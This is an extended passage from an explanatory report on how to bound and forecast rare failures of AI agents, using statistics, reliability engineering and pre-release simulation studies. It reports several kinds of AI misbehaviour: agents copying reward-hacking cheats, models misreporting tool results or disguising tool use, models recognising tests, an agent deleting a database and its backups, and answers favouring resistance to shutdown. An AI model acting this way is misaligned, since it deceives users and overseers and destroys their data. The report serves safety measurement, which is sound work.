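**upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/(*n* × sensitivity)**

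If monitoring detects 10% of failures, a million sessions with no recorded failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 30 failures per million. At the 13.6% detection rate that Anthropic's testers achieved on planted commands, the upper bound is 22 per million.

Sensitivity also varies by type of harm. The owner of a live database will almost certainly notice its deletion, so sensitivity is close to 100% even if the agent's own log shows nothing wrong. Sensitivity could be close to zero for a hiring bias that emerges only across many companies, and then a clean record sets no useful bound on the rate of harm. Planted failures measure sensitivity only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

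### Failures that happen together

Independence is a more fragile assumption. Suppose runs come in groups of *m* that share something, such as a customer's instructions, and that any two runs in a group have correlation *ρ* (rho). A correlation of 0 means that one run's failure says nothing about another's, and 1 means that the whole group succeeds or fails together. The record is then worth fewer independent runs than it contains:

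**effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)**

A million runs in groups of 1,000 with *ρ* = 0.1 count as about 9,900 independent runs, so the bound rises from three failures per million to about 300.

A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a faulty instruction makes a tenth of the runs fail in a few groups and has no effect on the others. The correlation within groups is then about 0.1. An affected group would have about 100 failures and would almost certainly be noticed, so a clean record means that none of the 1,000 groups was affected. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of groups could still be affected in future. With a tenth of their runs failing, the overall failure rate would be 0.03%, or 300 per million runs. This is close to the worst case for rare failures, and other patterns with the same correlation can give a much lower bound.

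| Assumptions about a million clean runs | Upper bound per million | Failures allowed in the next hundred million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all failures detected | 3 | 300 |
| Independent, 10% detected | 30 | 3,000 |
| Groups of 1,000, *ρ* = 0.1, all detected | about 300 | about 30,000 |

The two corrections do not simply multiply. A monitor that catches 10% of failures at random would almost certainly catch at least one of the 100 failures in an affected group. But if it misses all of them for the same reason, clustering does not make the group easier to detect.

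*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence that agents' failures can be correlated. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In each experiment, agents received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

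When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. The experiments in which Vaid planted the cheats are better evidence of copying. Planting one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1.

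Agents can also fail together without seeing each other's work. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 4 of 68 cheated when not told this. A company that put such a sentence in all its agents' instructions could raise all their failure rates at once.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

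These results don't give a value of *ρ* for real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Undesired behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in a real incident, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

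The largest group is all the sessions that use the same model. If a new release has a dangerous flaw, millions of clean sessions with the previous release may reveal little about it, and the relevant sample size is the number of releases. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, after ten safe releases, there is about an 8% chance that the next one is unsafe.

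### When a few events carry most of the loss

Counting failures also treats them all alike, although one may cost ten dollars and another a billion. If a failure costs a billion dollars, a bound of three failures per million sessions still allows an expected loss of $3,000 per session.

The Pareto distribution is a common model of heavy-tailed losses. Above some minimum loss, the chance that an event costs more than *x* is

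**(minimum / *x*)<sup>*α*</sup>**

The tail exponent *α* describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a lower *α* means a heavier tail. At *α* = 1.1, losses ten times as large are only about 13 times as rare, so large losses account for much of the total.

The share of the total that comes from the worst events follows in two steps. The cut-off for the worst fraction *f* of events is the minimum multiplied by *f*<sup>−1/*α*</sup>. Losses above any cut-off average *α*/(*α* − 1) times that cut-off, provided that *α* is greater than 1. Multiplying this average by *f* and dividing by the mean of all losses gives

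**share of all loss from the worst fraction *f* = *f*<sup>1 − 1/*α*</sup>**

| Tail exponent *α* | Share of loss from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 32% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |

With tails this heavy, the average of past losses is usually lower than the true mean. If the minimum loss is $1,000 and *α* is 1.1, the true mean is $11,000. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing no losses from the worst 0.1% of the distribution, and the losses in such records average about $5,100. In large samples, the observed average is below the true mean about 91% of the time. In the remaining cases it is too high, sometimes by a huge amount, because the record includes a disaster.

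An analyst who knew *α* could correct for this, but *α* is hard to estimate because only the largest losses provide much information about it. A standard estimate has a standard error of about *α*/√*k*, where *k* is the number of large losses used. With 50 large losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. If *α* were 1.53, the worst 0.1% of events would account for 9% of the total loss. If *α* were 1 or below, the theoretical mean would be infinite, and observed averages would tend to keep rising as more events were recorded.

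The analyst also has to decide where the tail begins, and if companies disclose large losses more often than small ones, the public record will make the tail look heavier than it is. Extreme value theory provides formal methods for extrapolating from the largest observed values, but the results are subject to the same uncertainty. Nobody has established a tail exponent for harm caused by AI agents, or shown that the harm follows a Pareto distribution, so the values of 1.1 and 1.2 are only illustrations.

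### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem when aircraft began to depend on software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target would fail on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure, and they would need several failures for a good estimate.

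Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to the debugging records of six programs and extrapolated to the same target. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would have taken from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the fixed program needs its own long run without failures.

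Littlewood and Strigini put the point as a prediction. If an observer begins with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees *n* clean hours, the chance of at least *t* more without a failure is

**chance of *t* more clean hours = *n*/(*n* + *t*)**

So after a thousand clean hours, there is a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be clean. For independent agent sessions, the same formula gives a 50% chance that a million clean sessions will be followed by another million, but only about a 1% chance that the next hundred million will all be clean.

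Adding a second safeguard helps less than one might hope because two safeguards tend to miss the same cases, as they did in Anthropic's approval experiment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is difficult, so a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that no one can know a complex system is extremely reliable before it has a very long operating record. Such systems may still exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

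Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, meeting the same target would take about 1.3 years of testing. Cheap computing has made more such tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that doubt then shifts to the test itself, for example whether the program that judges the answers is correct. They also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence its designers can collect, and complain that other writers wrongly credit them with a fixed numerical limit.

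Tests of agents use much lower reliability targets. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents audited patients' medical records and passed the hardest cases to a clinician. The researchers asked how much human review each of 16 agent systems would need to reach 76% reliability. Their method treats the 750 cases as independent draws. Even if a system had handled every case correctly, the rule of three would still give an upper bound on its error rate of one in 250.

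### Measuring crashes, injuries and deaths

Driverless cars show which harms become measurable first. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far such cars would have to drive to match the record of human drivers in the United States. The first column of distances comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate a rate of this size to within 20% |
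|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

All three figures are calculated at 95% confidence. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, and deaths are so rare that collecting 96 takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion.

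Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered a comparable distance. According to Waymo's safety data, they had driven about 271 million miles without a person at the wheel in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. They were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, a difference of 55.

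These figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,030, and about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If random variation in Waymo's counts is the only source of error, the true reduction is between about 79% and 85% for injury crashes and between about 85% and 99% for serious ones. Both reductions are clear, but the estimate for serious crashes is less precise because it rests on about three crashes.

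Deaths remain much harder to assess. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed, and it is only 3% of what a reasonably precise estimate requires. The national rate is also a rough comparison for city driving. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the record is weaker evidence about other roads.

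Estimating a severe harm from a frequent one is also risky. An analyst who assumed that serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. That error would have been cautious, but the same assumption could underestimate severe harm from agents. An update could make an agent less likely to delete files by mistake but more likely to delete a whole database.

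### Evidence other than counting

Kalra and Paddock's long distances apply when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with their conclusion under that condition. Knowledge of similar systems, of how a failure arises, or of what limits the damage can support stronger claims than driving alone.

A Bayesian analysis combines such knowledge with the record by starting from a prior, a judgment of how likely each failure rate is, made before seeing the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that real prior knowledge is especially valuable when no failure has occurred, partly because standard priors meant to represent ignorance can give different results. For example, after a million clean sessions, Littlewood and Strigini's prior gives a 1% chance that the next hundred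 million will also be clean, while another common prior gives 10%.

The same paper warns that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when people treat it as an estimate. Suppose an established safeguard has failed 100 times in 100,000 trials, and a new one has not failed in 2,000. The upper bounds are about 0.12% and 0.15%, which favours the established safeguard. But the same reasoning that gave an 8% risk after ten safe releases puts the new safeguard's expected failure rate at 0.05%, half the established safeguard's 0.1%.

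A strong prior, however, can easily outweigh the observed data. If an analyst treats experience with earlier models as equal to 99 million clean sessions and then observes another million, the estimated chance that the next 100 million will be clean is 50%, compared with 1% without the assumption about earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong priors only if they have a scientific basis, and they found that combining a good development record with a long clean test improved confidence only modestly.

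Evidence about how failures arise can be more powerful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original gives a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses.

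With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If all 500 answers were harmless, counting alone would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on small open-weight models giving single answers, not on agents doing long tasks. They also found that slightly rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may not apply to a similar one.

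Logical proof can sometimes replace a failure rate. If engineers are 99% sure that a small permission-checking program has no faults, the chance that a fault in it will ever cause a failure is at most 1%, however many sessions follow. A record of sessions without failures can't provide a limit that holds for any number of future sessions. Littlewood and Strigini see value in evidence that a program has no faults, especially for long-lived systems, but they caution that a proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

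If the possible loss is limited, there is less need to prove that failures are extremely rare. Under UK nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. An agent's owner can similarly keep backups where the agent cannot delete them, or have a bank enforce a spending limit.

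A limit also makes the average loss easier to estimate. In the Pareto example with *α* = 1.1, capping each loss at $1 million lowers the true mean from $11,000 to about $6,000. The average of 1,000 incidents would then have a standard error of about $1,000. The cap has to hold when the agent fails, so it should not depend on the agent's judgement. Capping each agent separately can still allow a large total loss if failures are correlated. With a limit of $1,000 each, 100,000 agents that make the same mistake on the same day can lose $100 million.

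## Experiments that forecast misbehaviour from recorded use

A clean record with one model is weak evidence about how the next will behave. But before releasing a new model, a developer can test it using records of how people used the old one. Researchers have found two ways to do this. One is to replay old conversations with the new model and count how often it misbehaves. The other is to measure how close the model comes to misbehaving on a small sample of requests, then extrapolate to a much larger number of requests.

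### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the first approach Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues, who developed it there, describe five steps:

1. Sample real conversations with the current model at random. Cut each one off just after a message from the user, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
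3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any that turn up to the list of known ones.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

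For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to add up some expenses. The simulation keeps the request, discards GPT-5.2's reply and has GPT-5.4 answer. If GPT-5.4 uses its web browser to do the sum but presents this as a search, the grader records a case of "calculator hacking", a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1.

Conventional tests use prompts written or selected because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so they give a poor idea of how often trouble occurs in ordinary use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from a test, it labelled about 99% or more of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

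The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including producing hateful content, inventing facts and misreporting what a tool had returned. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the simulation. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

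### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test set, made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so in seven (54%). The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would decrease but which rose by about two-thirds.

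Those 13 cases all come from the nine behaviours that the usual test set covers. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It scored better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change that much.

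The table shows three good forecasts and three bad ones, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
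| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In each of the last three rows, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose. The usual test set covers none of these three behaviours, so the 92% figure excludes them. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, which is too large an error to be due to chance. In 200,000 replies, the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would give about three cases, and the observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would give about 70.

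Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across the three releases. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some of the behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and common ones mostly stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of nearly 0.9 both for the simulation and for the assumption of no change.

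A few of the 20 behaviours largely determine the p-value, because the scoring rule gives the most weight to frequent behaviours and large errors. The simulation lost most on invented facts and calculator hacking, and gained most on misreported tool results. A test like this could easily fail to detect a modest advantage. After seeing the results, the researchers also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this and another mistake made the simulation look worse in both of its planned comparisons, and they reported the corrected figures.

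To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the conversations and the model both matched real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the episode shows how much forecasts can depend on technical details. Calculator hacking involves a tool, and agents depend on tools at almost every step of their work.

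### What the main study could not see

Williams and colleagues left out most agent work by excluding ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees' chats and any conversation with an attached file. The median error of 1.5 therefore applies to consumer chat and may not carry over to an agent with access to a company's live systems.

It also could not measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, by OpenAI's estimate. A sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs at that rate. In a service that handled 100 million messages a day, the same behaviour would occur about 500 times daily.

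Rarer failures are harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They add that this would still miss a failure that arises from a new ability if old conversations give the model no occasion to use it.

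The floor is separate from the study's threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, which applies to new kinds of misbehaviour in real use after release. Before the results came in, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above that rate. They reasoned that a behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. They assumed that their automated search would find anything that appeared ten times, and it found nothing new.

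The conclusion depends on that assumption, which has little evidence to support it. The search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this only after the release, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

Some of the grading also depends on the model's written reasoning. The grader for invented facts, for example, looks for replies that present a claim as true when the reasoning indicates it is false. If a later model stopped recording this in its reasoning, its measured rate would fall even if it invented just as many facts. This is already a concern, because Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is drastically harder to monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists Deployment Simulation among its methods.

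### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. If the new model calls a tool to read a file, the test environment has to supply the contents as they were during the original session. If the model issues a command to delete a database, running the command could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, all with the full state of the code available. The simulating model could see what had happened in the original session and had a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services.

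To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a model the real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

When researchers reran real GPT-5.4 sessions with the same model, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the originals, with differences just about within the margin of error. They then ran GPT-5.5 on the same sessions before its release and found it more misaligned in most categories.

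These results are encouraging because they suggest that simulated tools can be realistic enough to keep the rates roughly right. They are weaker evidence than the chat study, which compared forecasts for a new model with what that model later did. Simulated tools are also easiest to make realistic when the new model behaves like the old one. The simulator can copy the recorded result if the new model runs the same command, but it has to generate a new one if the model does something else, which is especially likely when the model fails in a new way.

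The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, whose use of agents is far from typical. A simulated tool also cannot reproduce what nobody recorded. In the PocketOS case, the coding agent's deletion call destroyed the backups too because of how the hosting company stored them. A simulator given only the code might have returned a routine confirmation, leaving the grader with no evidence of a disaster.

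### Using public conversations

Few people outside an AI company can see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The people in these chats got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their conversations. For three GPT-5 models, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would show more of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a release decision.

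*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is a wide margin, though the rates span four orders of magnitude. Tests with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those chats.

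The forecasts were worse for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the dataset contains little that resembles a long job with tools.

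Public collections of chats, such as WildChat, allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat might therefore reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or, more cautiously, that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as poor judgement about when to refuse. They do not know which explanation is right. If the second is right, a model could rank well on both and still have a rare, dangerous flaw.

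### Extrapolating from near misses

Deployment Simulation can count a behaviour only if it appears in the simulation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

Experiments that forecast misbehaviour rely on the fact that a model does not always give the same answer to the same request. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. The *elicitation probability* *p* of a request is the chance that a randomly generated answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. A test that takes one answer per request records only a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to fail.

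The method asks how high *p* will be for the worst requests in a large deployment. It first converts each probability into a score:

**ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)**

A higher score means a riskier request. The conversion spreads out the small probabilities, so that 0.06% becomes −2.0 and 1.1% becomes −1.5.

Jones and colleagues found that among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

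**ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b***

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect this. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. To fit *a* and *b*, the researchers use only the ten highest scores in the test. They then define *Q*(*n*) as the score that one request in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among *n* requests. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving gives

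**Q(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a***

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests, and the line through the ten highest scores has *a* = −4.605 and *b* = −13.816. For 100,000 requests, ln *n* is 11.513, so the forecast score is −(11.513 − 13.816)/(−4.605) = −0.5. Converting this back gives a probability of about 19%. The same line gives the other rows:

| Requests | Highest expected score | Chance of failure on that request |
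|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the size of the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests, it would probably have seen no failures. It could then have used the rule of three to put the average failure rate below 0.3%, but not to find out that some requests in a larger deployment might fail one time in five.

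A related quantity is the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. If the requests have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> and each gets one answer, that chance is

**1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)**

The chance that an AI agent misbehaves at least once across many requests can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce misbehaviour. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance of at least one instance is 63%.

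Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old. A model wrote 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests from as few as 100, so the largest extrapolation was 900-fold. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000.

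Despite these figures, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been wrong by far more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so even a huge relative error could be small in absolute terms. For safety decisions, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

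The researchers also tested the method on choices closer to those an agent makes. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. On individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers caution that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

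Extending the line from 1,000 test requests to a billion requests in real deployments would be a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked the method over that range. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the general technique, notes that evaluating how well such extrapolations perform is extremely difficult in practice.

### Measuring each request more accurately

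In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because measuring that chance directly would have required generating a great many answers to each request. A model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many other ways, so this estimate can be far too low.

Angell and colleagues addressed that weakness in April 2026. Their method estimates the chance that a model will give any answer that a judge model classifies as harmful. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly.

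They also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it had complied at least once with 74%. More sampling could also change how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in a small number of trials but less safe after about a thousand answers per request.

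The researchers then had another model write 25 rewordings of each request and used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If *F*(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is

**1 − *F*(τ)<sup>*n*</sup>**

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Angell and colleagues took *F* directly from the risks they had measured, without extrapolating. If no measured request exceeds a 50% risk, *F*(50%) is 1 and the formula gives a zero chance that any future request will, however many there are. They also split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group would have had a very similar one in the first. The paper's main contribution to forecasting is a better measurement of each request's risk, which could replace the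 proxy in the straight-line method. No one has yet combined the two and tested them on an agent.

### Whether future use resembles past use

Both approaches assume that the requests in the sample are like those the model will receive later. For consumer chat over a few months, this assumption held fairly well. The GPT-5.4 forecasts came from conversations at most about three and a half months older than the ones used to check them, and changes in what people asked caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5. Misbehaviour rates still varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions may have caused some of the variation.

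The assumption is much less safe for agents. WildChat's poor results on agent-like behaviours show what can happen when old conversations lack the kind of work people do now. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made a request for a full day's work grew about twelvefold in five months. A simulation based on sessions from the start of that period would have contained few such requests. People may also ask for different things when a new model can do more, and attackers look for whatever works on the model they are attacking.

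The forecast can fail even if use does not change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the straight-line method to WildChat prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They divided the prompts at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, so both came from the same source. For all eleven models, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

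Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast line will be too low if the true curve bends upwards beyond the test data, or if the deployment contains a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. In the earlier example with 1,000 test requests, suppose that one request in 20,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail 90% of the time. The test set would have a 95% chance of containing none of these. A deployment of 100,000 requests would contain about five, and the worst would have a 90% chance of failure instead of the predicted 19%. Random noise cannot account for eleven underestimates, because it usually makes the forecast too high.

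Forecasts become less accurate when use changes between testing and deployment. In another experiment, users tried to trick a model into revealing a password. The forecast's average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test set contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained the other types.

Because the shape of the curve depends on the model, they propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict from a small sample. In a small model, a light version of this training cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a large set of examples that includes the rare kinds of request, so it cannot prepare a model for a kind that nobody has collected. They also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, but they found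 no sign of this when they checked.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in current use and refit the line as requests come in. The forecast would then depend less on old data, but the developer would learn about a new kind of request only after people had started making it.

### Losses, long tasks and groups of agents

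Both approaches estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way. This is evidence about the chance of failure, one of the four terms that determine expected loss, but not about the average loss. GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. The grader would count one case whether a model made up a museum's opening hours or an agent falsely claimed to have finished a backup just before the user deleted the original.

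Extreme value theory does not fill this gap. The straight-line method uses it to describe the highest probabilities of failure, which cannot exceed 100%, whereas financial losses have no upper limit. A line fitted to elicitation scores gives no information about the tail exponent of those losses.

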